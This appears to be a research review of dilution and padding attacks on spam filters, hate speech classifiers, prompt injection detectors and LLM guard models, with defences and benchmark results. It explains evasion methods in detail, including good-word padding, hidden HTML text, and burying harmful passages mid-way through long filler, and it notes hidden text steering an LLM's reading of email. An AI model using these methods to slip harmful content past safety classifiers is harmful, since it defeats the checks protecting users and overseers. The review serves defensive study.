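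To test the attack, they padded spam with words drawn at random from lists of 1,000 good words, adding just enough to get each message through, up to a limit of 100. The padding reduced the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 63% or 87%, depending on the list, and the amount that the maximum entropy filter blocked by more than 99.7%. After retraining on another 5,000 messages in which the spam was padded, both filters blocked within 1.4% of the amount of spam they had blocked before the attack, whether or not the test messages were padded.

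The experiment favoured retraining in two ways. The padding in the new training data came from the same word lists as that in the test. Lowd and Meek also copied the new messages up to 100 times to give them extra weight, and chose the number of copies that worked best on the test data. They describe the experiments as preliminary, and say that success in practice depends on whether the operator retrains faster than spammers find new words.

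Spammers can also add whole passages instead of single words. Webb, Chitti and Pu (2006), in *An experimental evaluation of spam filter performance and robustness against attack*, camouflaged spam by combining it with portions of legitimate messages, drawing on about half a million spam emails and as many legitimate ones. Spam made up two thirds of the text in some camouflaged messages and one third in others, far more than the harmful share of a long document with one bad paragraph. According to Zhou, Jorgensen and Inge, in *Countering Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters with Instance Differentiation*, the accuracy of four different filters fell from as high as 98% on normal mail to between 50% and 75% on camouflaged mail. Training on an even mixture of normal and camouflaged messages, with all the camouflaged ones labelled as spam, recovered some of the lost accuracy.

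If spam is full of ordinary words, a filter trained with this labelling may treat those words as signs of spam and start blocking legitimate mail. In a 2004 experiment that Graham-Cumming describes, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. Precision, the percentage of flagged messages that really are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They suggested treating common words as neutral, since anyone can guess them. An attacker can also cause such damage on purpose. Nelson and co-authors reported in 2008 that controlling just 1% of the training messages was enough to make SpamBayes unusable. An operator who retrains on incoming mail therefore has to check whether padded spam is making the filter more likely to block legitimate messages.

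### Scoring the parts of a message separately

Retraining reduces the weight of particular good words, but the filter still adds up the evidence from all the words in an email. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, changed how the filter combines evidence. They split each email into parts and applied the multiple instance rule, which classifies an email as spam if at least one part is spam. They trained the filter using only the labels of whole emails.

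The filter gives each part j a probability p_j of being spam, calculated from a weighted sum of its words. It then combines the parts as follows:

P(message is spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n)

The product is the probability that every part is innocent, if the parts are independent. Suppose the spam is in one part with a probability of 0.95 and the filler is in another with 0.02. The result is 1 − 0.05 × 0.98, or 0.951. Even filler with a probability of zero leaves 0.95. Good words can lower the score only if they end up in the same part as the spam, so the defence depends on the method of splitting. Jorgensen and colleagues tried four:

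- Split-half cuts the email in the middle.
- Split-term sorts the words into three groups, typical of spam, typical of legitimate mail and neutral, according to their frequencies in the training data.
- Split-projection treats the email as a list of numbers, one for each word, and compares it with a typical spam message and a typical legitimate one. One part keeps what the email has in common with the spam pattern, and the other what it has in common with the legitimate pattern.
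- Split-subtraction also uses two parts, the email minus the average legitimate message and the email minus the average spam message.

They tested the methods on 36,674 emails from a public collection released in 2006. They sorted the emails by date into eleven batches, then trained the filters on each batch and tested them on the next to imitate real use. They added up to 500 good words, drawn at random from a list of 1,000, to half of the spam in each test batch. Each filter used only the 500 most informative words in its training data, so about nine in ten of the added words had no effect.

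The table gives recall before and after this attack, with the threshold set so that 90% of flagged messages were spam. The last column comes from a harsher test, in which the attacker knew every good word the filter used and added them all to every spam message.

| Filter | No padding | 500 good words in half the spam | All good words in all the spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 96.3% | 92.7% | 74.3% |
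| Split-half | 97.2% | 67.3% | 41.6% |
| Split-projection | 93.8% | 60.7% | 46.6% |
| Split-subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% | 34.8% |
| Logistic regression, unsplit | 98.6% | 56.7% | 5.7% |
| Support vector machine, unsplit | 98.4% | 53.1% | 3.4% |
| Naive Bayes, unsplit | 98.4% | 50.0% | 5.5% |

Half of the spam was unpadded, so the middle column understates how much padding reduced detection. If logistic regression still caught 98.6% of the unpadded half, it caught only about 15% of the padded half. On the same assumption, split-half caught about 37% of the padded messages and split-term about 89%.

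This comes from splitting the emails, not from the learning algorithm. When Jorgensen and colleagues ran the algorithm with each email as a single part, it behaved almost exactly like ordinary logistic regression. Only split-term reliably separated the good words from the spam. In split-subtraction, both parts still contain the entire email, including the filler. In split-projection, the spam pattern has negative values for many words typical of legitimate mail, so adding those words weakens the match.

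Split-half separates spam from filler at the end of a message only while the filler is short. If a spammer appends 500 words to a 100-word advertisement, the first half of the email contains the advertisement and 200 words of filler. The number of parts is fixed, so the parts grow with the message and the filler dilutes the spam again. Jorgensen and colleagues think this is why split-half's performance declined only after about 50 words were added. Scattering the filler through the message reduced split-half's recall to 50.6%, compared with 67.3% when the filler was appended. The other three methods ignore word order, so scattering the filler did not make them more vulnerable.

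Split-term has a different weakness because it depends on which words the filter already classes as innocent. Against an attacker with full knowledge, its recall fell to 74.3% and its precision to 77.2%. Jorgensen and colleagues considered every filter in that test defeated for practical purposes, though they thought it unrealistic for an attacker to know so much.

The good words were also useful evidence. When the researchers discarded the neutral and legitimate groups and kept only the words typical of spam, padding had no effect, but the filter never caught more than 75.7% of spam, even without padding. Logistic regression trained only on spam words caught at most 72.3%.

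These figures would be worse at the lower false alarm rates that chatbot operators use. About two thirds of the collection is spam, so a filter with 97% recall and 90% precision flags roughly a fifth of legitimate mail. The experiment therefore ranks the splitting methods, but gives little indication of how much padded spam they would catch if they could flag only one legitimate message in a thousand.

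The same study tested retraining on padded spam. Adding ten good words to half of the training spam raised logistic regression's recall on the 500-word attack by 32.1%. Once the training spam contained 30 added words, good words began to make a test message more likely to be flagged. Split-term's recall fell by about 5.5% after this training, but it was still the best filter. As in the Hotmail experiment, the padding in the training data and in the test came from the same list, so the results don't show how well retrained filters detect spam padded with new words.

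A filter based on data compression resisted the attack by accident, because by default it used only the first 2,500 bytes of a message. It decides whether a message is spam by checking whether a model of spam or a model of legitimate mail compresses it better. The attack appended the good words at the end, so truncation removed many of them, although truncation can also hide a harmful passage from a classifier. Recall under attack fell to 70.2% when the limit was raised to 5,000 bytes, and to 62.7% at 10,000 bytes.

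### Weights that can never be negative

A filter can also rule out good words altogether. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers whose weights could not fall below zero. Let x_i be 1 if word i occurs in the message and 0 if it does not, and let w_i be its weight. The filter flags a message if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_nx_n ≥ c

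where c is a positive constant learned in training. Every term is zero or more, so adding a word either raises the total or leaves it unchanged. A classifier with this property is called monotone. Words typical of legitimate mail still influence training, where they help to set c, but their own weights end up at zero. The method is easy to implement, because the training program only has to reset any negative weight to zero after each step.

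The protection depends on the filter adding the weights without dividing by length. If the filter averaged them, filler words with zero weight would still lower the score.

Fleshman and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows every weight in the filter and can add anything to a message but remove nothing. On two public spam collections, from 2006 and 2007, ordinary logistic regression missed every spam message once the attacker had added seven words in one collection and four in the other. The attack never succeeded when the weights were constrained to be non-negative, but accuracy on unpadded mail fell from 96.5% to 82.6% on the 2006 collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the 2007 collection. The published precision and recall imply that the constrained filters flagged about 15% and 7% of legitimate mail, which many email users would find worse than the spam.

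The paper compares its results on the 2006 collection with those of Jorgensen and colleagues under a fully informed attacker. The non-negative filter had 82.0% recall and 91.2% precision, compared with 74.3% and 77.2% for split-term. The comparison is rough because the non-negative filter used 10,000 words instead of 500, and the two studies divided the mail into training and test sets differently. No choice of added words can reduce the non-negative filter's recall, a guarantee that split-term lacks.

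The same paper shows how such a guarantee can fail in a more complicated model, MalConv, a neural network that classifies programs as malicious or benign from their raw bytes. In its tests, adding an unused section full of innocent-looking bytes got 95.4% of malicious files past the ordinary network. MalConv is vulnerable even though it takes the maximum of each internal feature over the whole file, because some features can represent signs of innocence and the final layer can give them negative weights. A maximum protects against filler only if it applies to scores for harm and no later step subtracts from them.

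With non-negative weights, the share that escaped fell to 0.6%, though in theory it should have been zero. The network fills short files to a fixed length with a special end-of-file value, which it had learned to treat as weak evidence of malware because malicious files in the training data tended to be short. Adding content to a file replaced some of these values and removed that evidence. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. Fleshman and colleagues suggest fixing the value's internal representation at zero so that it can't influence the result. Requiring non-negative weights reduced MalConv's accuracy on unmodified files from 94.1% to 89.4%.

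An attacker facing a monotone filter can still delete or reword the suspicious parts. This takes more effort than adding text, and Fleshman and colleagues count that as a benefit in itself. They also suggest using an accurate unconstrained model in normal conditions and a constrained one when there are signs of an attack. The system would need a reliable way to recognise an attack, and they propose using the constrained model's confidence, which they found to be much lower under attack.

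### Context that should lower suspicion

Unlike filler, some surrounding text affects whether a moderator should allow a sentence. Suppose a man writes to a councillor, "I will burn your office down," and a newspaper quotes the threat when it reports his arrest. A moderator should allow the sentence in the report because the words around it show that it is a quotation.

A monotone filter cannot distinguish a threatening letter from a report that quotes the threat. If the threat alone exceeds the threshold, so does any text that contains it, because added words never lower the score. The operator can only flag both or pass both, and more training data would not change that. Scoring sentences separately and taking the maximum has the same result, as does the multiple instance rule if one of the parts is the quotation alone.

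A monotone classifier is much better suited to detecting weapon instructions than to moderating threats or abuse. Working instructions for a weapon are as useful to a reader inside a news report as they are alone, so innocent surrounding text shouldn't lower their score. But whether threats, insults and fraudulent offers do harm depends on who is addressing whom. A warning about a scam, for example, may have to quote the scam.

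Prompt injection detectors have a similar problem. In these attacks, someone plants instructions in a document or email, hoping an AI assistant will follow them. But security bulletins and technical manuals contain much of the same language. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, trained a linear detector on two collections of attacks and tested it on 339 harmless texts with suspicious-looking words. It flagged 65.2% of them. After they added similar texts to the training data, it flagged 0.6%, while its F1 score on one of the attack collections fell only from 0.770 to 0.730.

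Raising the threshold worked much less well. At a threshold that flagged only about 5% of the harmless texts, a detector caught just 36.9% of the attacks in one collection. The scores of attacks and harmless lookalikes overlapped too much for any single threshold to separate them, so the detector needed different weights.

A linear detector can learn to pass a security bulletin by reducing the weights of the suspicious words or by giving negative weights to other words typical of bulletins. The negative weights cause trouble because a linear detector gives a word the same weight wherever it occurs. Words that rightly lower the score of a bulletin will also lower the score of an attack pasted beneath a bulletin.

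A classifier that takes word order into account could in principle let "police have arrested a man who wrote" affect only the quotation that follows, and ignore ten paragraphs about the weather. An attacker could still present a real threat as a quotation, but this differs from padding because it depends on a false claim about the passage, which may take only a few words and would not become more convincing with more filler. To test whether a classifier uses context properly, an assessor needs both harmful passages with irrelevant filler and harmless quotations with the context that explains them.

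### Hidden text in today's email

Many current spam filters are neural networks rather than lists of word weights. Research on evading them still focuses mainly on the good word attack, according to the literature review in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025).

In the experiments of 2004 and 2005, the recipient could see the padding. A thousand extra words make an advertisement look odd and may bury its message. Spammers can avoid this problem by hiding the words. Most email is written in HTML, the language of web pages, which can make text invisible on the screen while leaving it in the source that a filter processes. The reader then sees only the spam, even though it may be a small share of the text in the source.

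In January 2025, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, reported that this practice, which it calls hidden text salting, had increased in the second half of 2024. In one example, a phishing email in English contained hidden French words, and Microsoft's filtering service labelled its language as French. This kind of filler doesn't have to lower a spam score directly, because if later checks depend on the language, a wrong label can send the message to checks designed for another language.

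A later report, Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, covers observations from March 2024 to July 2025. Attackers most often hid text in the body of the email, but also used attachments, headers and the inbox preview line. Only some of this text is padding, such as irrelevant paragraphs that dilute a message. Attackers also hid random characters inside brand names, which stops a filter from recognising the name regardless of the message's length.

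Talos also searched for common hiding methods in emails that customers had reclassified in August 2025, and found them far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. These emails are largely ones the filter got wrong, so they are not a representative sample. Legitimate senders also hide content, including tracking images and alternative layouts for phones, so a filter that blocked every email with hidden content would cause many false alarms.

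Language models are vulnerable as well. Talos gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the full source of a phishing email and asked about the email's intent. A very small amount of hidden text changed the answer from "neutral" to "positive". In a second test, hidden text changed the model's description of the email from a request for action to an attempt to schedule a meeting. Both tests used the same email, so they don't show how often the method works. The hidden text probably changed how the model interpreted the message, since it was much too short for dilution to be a likely explanation.

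Talos recommends removing invisible text before the email reaches any classifier. Unlike retraining, this works against hidden filler whatever words it contains. It does nothing about visible filler, and it works only if the filter and the recipient end up with the same text. An AI assistant that processes the full source of an email also receives the hidden text, so a filter that checks only the visible part could miss instructions planted for the assistant.

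Hashmi and colleagues tested padding on a detector built to protect email assistants. Their full system combines linear text classifiers with fixed rules and a check on whether an email asks for actions the user did not request. Adding random harmless emails to the attacks did not reduce recall, and adding those with the lowest risk scores reduced it only modestly. But recall at the strict threshold fell when they assumed an attacker who knew the model and added the words with the most negative weights, whether before or after the attack.

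The paper gives no figures for the size of that fall. The detector was already weak in places, catching only 2.33% of the attacks in one test collection at its strict threshold. Still, the pattern matches what Lowd and Meek found in 2005. Random filler had little effect on either linear system, and an attacker who knew or could discover the weights needed no new technique. Testing either system with only random padding would have missed this weakness.

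## Toxicity and hate speech detection in long texts

Toxicity and hate speech classifiers are usually trained on single comments, whereas spam filters are trained on whole emails, the kind of text they later classify. Faeze Ghorbanpour and Alexander Fraser, in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, describe three datasets used in this research, for hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. They consist mainly of tweets and Wikipedia comments, and a typical entry is one sentence of about 30 tokens. An insult makes up much of a text that short, so training on such data gives a classifier almost no examples of an insult that fills 1% of a text. Yet moderators and developers apply these classifiers to forum threads, articles and web pages.

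Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity, is the best-known example. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) describes a model pretrained on sequences of at most 512 bytes, or roughly 85 words of English. Hartmann and colleagues, citing work by Anna Talas and Alice Hutchings, report that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit its published documentation omitted. This fault is truncation rather than dilution. It matters because people used Perspective on more than comments. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used it to filter training data for language models, and a single web page in such data can run to thousands of words.

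### Innocent words added to hateful comments

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tried the spammers' good word attack on hate speech classifiers. They rebuilt seven models from four earlier papers. Two relied on short character sequences and five on words. They appended 10 to 50 random words to each hateful comment in the test data. These were either common English words or common words from the benign comments in the model's training data.

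The table gives F1 scores for the hateful class. The benign comments were unchanged, so each fall in F1 comes from hateful comments that the model no longer caught. CNN+GRU and LSTM are neural networks that process a text as a sequence of words.

| Model | Training and test data | No added words | Common English words | Words from benign comments | Words from benign comments, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
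| Logistic regression, characters | Wikipedia, personal attacks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Small neural network, characters | Wikipedia, personal attacks | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| CNN+GRU, words | Twitter, hate speech against all other tweets | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| CNN+GRU, words | Twitter, racism and sexism | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| CNN+GRU, words | Twitter, hate against refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
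| LSTM, words | Twitter, racism and sexism | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression, words | Twitter, three classes | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Character models were much more robust than word models in the paper's other tests, which altered the hateful words themselves. An altered word may be unknown to a word model but still share most of its character sequences with the original. Padding leaves the hateful text intact, so character models lose this advantage. Gröndahl and colleagues conclude that padding affected both kinds of model comparably.

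Even that comparison may make the character models look more robust than they are. The Wikipedia comments averaged 84 words and the tweets about 20, so if 30 words were added to each, the original text would make up 74% of an average Wikipedia comment but only 40% of an average tweet. The character models lost about a third of their F1 score on the Wikipedia comments, where the dilution was milder.

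The effect depended on both the training data and the network design. Adding common words lowered the same CNN+GRU design's score from 0.76 to 0.64 on one dataset and from 0.69 to 0.18 on another. On the racism and sexism data, this design was far more robust than the LSTM. The three-class model's score barely changed because the model had to distinguish hateful tweets from merely offensive ones as well as from ordinary ones. About three quarters of its data was offensive, and common English words are little evidence that a tweet is offensive rather than hateful.

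Retraining on padded comments recovered most of the lost performance in five models. It helped the weakest CNN+GRU model only partly and made the three-class model worse. As in the spam experiments, the training and test data used the same kind of padding. The paper's title refers to a further test in which "love" was the only added word, but that test also altered the hateful text, so its results don't isolate the effect of adding the word.

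Gröndahl and colleagues attribute the weakness to classifiers that decide by "*prevalence* instead of *presence*", contrary to the multiple instance rule. They also claim, too strongly, that enough added material can in principle force any text classifier to give a chosen answer. This does not hold for a filter with only non-negative word weights, or for one that scores parts of the text separately and takes the maximum.

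The researchers suggest returning to keyword methods, which count signs of hate and ignore everything else. These methods are robust to padding, but they would have just as much trouble with friendly swearing as Perspective does. In the same paper, inserting a curse word into "I love you" raised Perspective's toxicity score from 0.02 to 0.77.

### Language models asked to find the harmful sentences

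Chat-style language models can process a whole thread at once and need no special training to look for abuse. Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested whether these models still find abuse as the text gets longer. They used Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, three open models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best current models.

Each test prompt was a numbered list of sentences drawn at random from one of the three datasets, and the model had to return the numbers of the harmful ones. The prompts ranged from 600 to 6,000 tokens and the share of harmful sentences from 5% to 50%, with 128 random trials for each setting. At about 30 tokens per sentence, a 5% share meant one harmful sentence among about 20 in the shortest prompts and ten among about 200 in the longest.

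The researchers first gave the models each sentence separately, with a yes-or-no question. Each cell below gives recall, then the false alarm rate derived from the published precision and the share of sentences flagged.

| Dataset | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 89.1% / 60% | 70.5% / 31% | 90.0% / 58% |
| Offensive language | 89.4% / 58% | 77.3% / 32% | 84.5% / 46% |
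| Toxic comments | 98.4% / 30% | 94.5% / 13% | 97.5% / 30% |

The models missed few toxic comments but flagged many harmless sentences. Checking each sentence separately and flagging a text if any sentence is judged toxic would therefore be useless here. Even at the lowest false alarm rate in the table, 13%, a text of 20 benign sentences would have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

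To test dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser held the number of harmful sentences fixed, at values from 10 to 100, and added benign ones to raise the total from 20 to as many as 200. Recall and precision both fell as the number of benign sentences grew, for all three models on all three datasets.

Adding harmless sentences lowers the harmful share of a prompt but also lengthens it, so a second experiment varied share and length separately. At every length tested, recall rose with the harmful share, and when the share was held constant, recall fell as the prompt grew. Qwen2.5 and Mistral, which accept longer inputs than Llama 3, showed the same pattern at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens. Recall was also lower in the long prompts than on single sentences, though some of that gap may come from the change of task, since listing numbers is harder than answering yes or no.

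In the paper's summary, performance is best at a harmful share of about 25%, as measured by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and benign sentences. Recall and precision on harmful sentences kept improving as the share rose to 50%, but the models became worse at recognising benign ones. For an operator worried about missed harm, 25% is therefore not an optimum, and harmful sentences are hardest to find when they are sparse.

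Position had a less uniform effect. In prompts of 1,500 tokens with a 25% harmful share, the researchers put all the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third, or spread them throughout. The models generally found the most harmful sentences when these were at the beginning and the fewest when they were at the end. Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two datasets, which Ghorbanpour and Fraser tentatively attribute to its sliding attention window. That explanation is doubtful, because the original Mistral 7B had a 4,096-token window, longer than the whole prompt. The test differs from one bad paragraph in a long document, since packing a quarter of the sentences into a third of the prompt makes that third 75% harmful.

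The models found explicit abuse more easily than implicit abuse, which relies on insinuation or background knowledge instead of openly abusive words. This was true in both single sentences and long prompts. On single sentences from a balanced sample of the offensive language data, Qwen2.5 caught 86.6% of explicit and 59.1% of implicit abuse, while Llama 3 caught 94.0% and 80.6%. But the dilution experiment mixed the two types, so it doesn't show whether filler hides implicit abuse faster than explicit abuse.

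### Right about the amount, wrong about the sentences

Models often listed about as many sentences as were actually harmful, even when many of the sentences they listed were not. Suppose 10 of 100 sentences are harmful and a model lists 10, of which 5 are correct. Its estimate of the harmful share is correct, but its recall and precision are both 50%.

In general,

listed sentences / harmful sentences = recall / precision

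so a correct count means only that recall equals precision, or that the misses and false alarms cancel out. Still, the estimates followed the true share as it changed from 5% to 50%, which a model that always listed the same proportion couldn't have achieved. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that seeing many sentences together gives a model a better idea of how many are harmful, without enough evidence or precise enough attention to pick them out.

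The effect of these errors depends on how the system uses the model's list of harmful sentences. A moderation tool that deletes the listed sentences would remove harmless ones and leave some abuse in place. A safeguard classifier following the multiple instance rule only has to detect that the text contains something harmful. If a model found just 30% of harmful sentences and its misses were independent, it would find at least one in a text containing ten about 97% of the time. If the text contained only one, it would find it 30% of the time. The study's falling recall therefore overstates the danger for texts with many harmful sentences, and an accurate count when 5% of sentences are harmful is weak evidence that a model would find one harmful sentence in a thousand.

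### Are random lists a fair test?

Ghorbanpour and Fraser used numbered lists of unrelated tweets so that they could vary length, share and position independently, which real documents don't allow. They acknowledge that the lack of a connected narrative may make the task easier. The numbering probably helps too, because it marks where each sentence begins and ends.

Other features make the lists harder than many real texts. The filler comes from the same datasets as the abuse, and the models wrongly flagged much of it even when they classified sentences one at a time. An insult stands out less among such tweets than it would in the minutes of a housing association. Taking a sentence out of its thread can also remove the clues that make implicit abuse recognisable.

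These differences have opposing effects, so the amount of recall lost on random lists is a poor guide to the loss on real threads. The finding that recall falls is better supported, because guard models also lost recall when Chen and colleagues surrounded harmful samples with ordinary Wikipedia text. A better test would insert abusive comments at known positions in real discussions and compare the results with those for the same comments in shuffled lists.

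### Sentence scores and summary scores

A service that returns only one score for a long comment doesn't show where the abuse is. According to Google's developer reference, *Perspective Comment Analyzer API*, Perspective could return a summary score for the whole comment and span scores for parts of it, each with the part's start and end positions in the text.

The reference gives no formula connecting the two. A client that receives the span scores can choose its own pooling rule, such as the maximum, and show a moderator the sentence responsible.

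Developers could easily overlook the span scores. Google's *Get started with Perspective API* uses the summary score as the comment's toxicity score. Developers had to request span scores with an extra setting, and the service returned them only if the model could produce them. In peRspective, a package for using the service from the programming language R, span scores were off by default and each covered one sentence, according to the package documentation's *unnest_scores* (2021). Because only the first 501 characters were scored, clients also had to split longer texts before sending them.

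Perspective's request format had separate fields for the article under discussion and for earlier comments. This suits threads because a classifier could use the context to interpret a comment without scoring the context too. But Hartmann and colleagues describe Perspective as context-free in practice, giving the same text the same score wherever it appeared. A moderator who pasted the earlier comments into the main text instead would have added filler to the text being scored.

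Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will remain active only until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most used open alternative, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions, so users who switch to it will still rely on a model trained on comments.

The closure of Perspective also limits what researchers can learn about how dilution affects it. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million text snippets, but nobody will be able to add filler to those snippets and score them again. Older results may not describe the final version either, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite one case in which rescoring a well-known set of prompts with a later version reduced the number labelled toxic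 by 49%.

### Training on the location of abuse

Toxic span detection changes the training task. Instead of one label for a comment, the classifier learns from labels that mark which words or sentences are abusive. If y_i is 1 for an abusive token and 0 for any other, and p_i is the probability that the classifier gives that token, training minimises

−Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)]

over all tokens. Each harmless token in an abusive comment now pushes its own probability down. When a classifier instead averages token scores and learns from one label per comment, every token in an abusive comment pushes its score up, including the harmless ones. At decision time, the span detector can flag a text if any token, or any short run of tokens, scores high enough. This is a form of maximum pooling, with the same resistance to filler and the same risk of false alarms on long texts.

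Perspective's interface let clients suggest corrected scores as training data, either for a whole comment or for specific parts with a marked beginning and end.

Word-level labels suit explicit abuse, where an annotator can underline the insult. Implicit abuse often has no such word. In the hate speech dataset that Ghorbanpour and Fraser used, 87% of the hateful sentences were implicit, and for many of these the only sensible span to label is the whole sentence. A sentence-level label is precise enough in a long document, since it can narrow the location of the abuse to one sentence in two hundred.

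Developers could produce such data cheaply by placing labelled sentences in longer texts, much as Ghorbanpour and Fraser built their test prompts, because the location of every harmful sentence would be known without further annotation. A classifier trained on this data might instead learn to detect the sudden change of topic or style around an inserted sentence. The training texts would therefore need harmless insertions too, and the test should include real threads in which people have marked the abuse.

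## How much harmful text guard models miss as inputs grow

Many guard models do well on short texts, but when Chen and colleagues tested 13 of them, average recall fell by 50 points as the texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words. Recall fell even though guard models only have to label text as safe or unsafe, which seems easier than what general-purpose models had to do, picking abusive sentences out of a list.

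### The LongGuard benchmark

Chen and colleagues took about 15,200 harmful and safe passages from 17 existing safety benchmarks and placed each one inside a longer text. The full text was one of eight lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768. The passage came at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.

The researchers made the filler by cutting 500,000 English Wikipedia articles into pieces of up to 2,048 characters. They ran a set of guard models on every piece and discarded any that at least one model flagged as unsafe, so that the filler would not trigger the classifiers by itself. They placed each passage once in randomly chosen filler and once in filler on a similar topic, for a total of 30,400 samples. At each length, 2,200 samples were harmful and 1,600 were safe. Nearly two thirds were prompts, and the rest were chatbot responses together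 with the user's question.

The results table has 15 rows for 13 models because two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard appear twice. These versions have a middle label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode. The selection below includes false alarms, which the paper reports as recall on safe text. The last column gives the percentage of outputs, on harmful and safe texts combined, that contained no usable label.

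| Model | Recall at 256 words | At 4,096 words | At 32,768 words | False alarms at 256 words | At 32,768 words | No usable label at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84% | 81% | 69% | 19% | 20% | 6.5% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 87% | 50% | 33% | 22% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner | 88% | 63% | 45% | 19% | 11% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 88% | 80% | 33% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
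| NemotronGuard V3 | 78% | 37% | 17% | 14% | 46% | 36% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 26% | 15% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 9% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 0.3% |
| WildGuard | 86% | 14% | 0.1% | 16% | 43% | 40% |
| ShieldGemma | 41% | 7% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over all 15 rows, recall was 73% at 256 words, 44% at 4,096 and 23% at 32,768, so more than half of the drop occurred by 4,096 words. (The averages of 76% and 25% given earlier count each model once, in strict mode.) In three rows recall rose slightly at the longest lengths, although Chen and colleagues write that it falls at every step. The largest rise was in NVIDIA's NemotronGuard V2, from 17% at 4,096 words to 25% at 32,768.

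Models that performed alike on short texts could differ widely on long ones. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b started within three points of each other. At full length, WildGuard caught two of the 2,200 harmful texts and gpt-oss-safeguard caught about 1,500. The OpenAI model's reasoning before it gives a verdict doesn't fully explain the gap, because GuardReasoner also reasons and lost 44 points. Size doesn't explain the differences either. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and ended at 7%, while PolyGuard has 7 billion and ended at 50%.

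### A reluctance to say "unsafe"

Average recall on safe text changed by only 1.3 points. The paper describes this as a fall, but the rows of its table average to a rise. As the text grew longer, false alarms became rarer in 11 of the 15 rows and more common only for the four models that often failed to produce a usable label.

Lowering the threshold for long texts might recover only part of the recall that a classifier loses as inputs grow. Llama Guard 3, which always produced a usable label at full length, flagged 66% of harmful texts and 8% of safe ones at 256 words, but only 14.5% and 1.8% at 32,768 words. If its scores follow normal curves of equal width, the average harmful text scored 1.8 standard deviations above the average safe one at 256 words, but only about 1 at 32,768, so the model had become worse at telling them apart. On that assumption, lowering the threshold until false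 alarms returned to 8% would raise recall at 32,768 words to about 36%, recovering less than half of the loss.

These false alarm rates are far above the 0.1% or so that operators of large chatbots tolerate. Some of the safe passages come from benchmarks that test whether models overreact to harmless requests, so they cause more false alarms than ordinary messages would. Still, a guard model held to a 0.1% false alarm rate would need a higher threshold for flagging text than the ones used in this experiment, so its recall would be lower at every length.

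### Missing labels and exceeded windows

Chen and colleagues counted any output without a label in the expected format as a wrong answer, so some of the recorded errors are missing labels rather than misjudgements. Such an output counted as a miss on a harmful text and a false alarm on a safe one. The published percentages imply that WildGuard gave no usable label for at least 37% of the longest harmful texts and wrongly labelled at least 31% of them safe. Missing labels could also account for up to 11 of the 15 points that gpt-oss-safeguard lost.

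An operator can handle a missing label much more easily than a wrong one, for example by sending the text to a second classifier. In a separate test with many-shot jailbreaks, YuFeng-XGuard had a recorded recall of 11%, but 88% of its outputs contained no usable label because the demonstrations in the prompt disrupted its output format. A system that blocked every unlabelled message would have stopped most of these attacks.

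Some texts were also too long for the models. ShieldGemma is built on Gemma 2, which has a context window of 8,192 tokens, so ShieldGemma's zero recall at 16,384 and 32,768 words is not evidence of dilution. But its recall had already fallen to 7% at 4,096 words, which should fit in the window. WildGuard's underlying model accepts 32,768 tokens, fewer than the longest texts contain, and its recall had also collapsed by 4,096 words. Context limits therefore exaggerate the decline at the longest lengths, but they can't explain the drop by 4,096 words.

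### Harmful share, position and kind of filler

When the harmful passage made up at least half of the text, the models caught 74% of harmful prompts and 84% of harmful responses. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 32% of the prompts and 34% of the responses. Averaging token scores would do worse. If harmful tokens score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, a passage that makes up 0.5% of the text raises the average by only 0.004. This grouping doesn't separate the effect of share from the effect of length, because a 100-word passage falls below 0.5% only in a text of more than 20,000 words.

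The position of the harmful passage affected recall even when the input length and the harmful share of the text were the same. For prompts, average recall was higher with the passage at the start or end than in the middle, by 7 points at 256 words and 31 points at 16,384 words. For responses, the gap grew from almost nothing to 18 points, and the start was the best position at every length. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models check both ends of a prompt for instructions, but check mainly the beginning of a response for signs of compliance. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* also found that general-purpose models usually did best when the harmful sentences came first.

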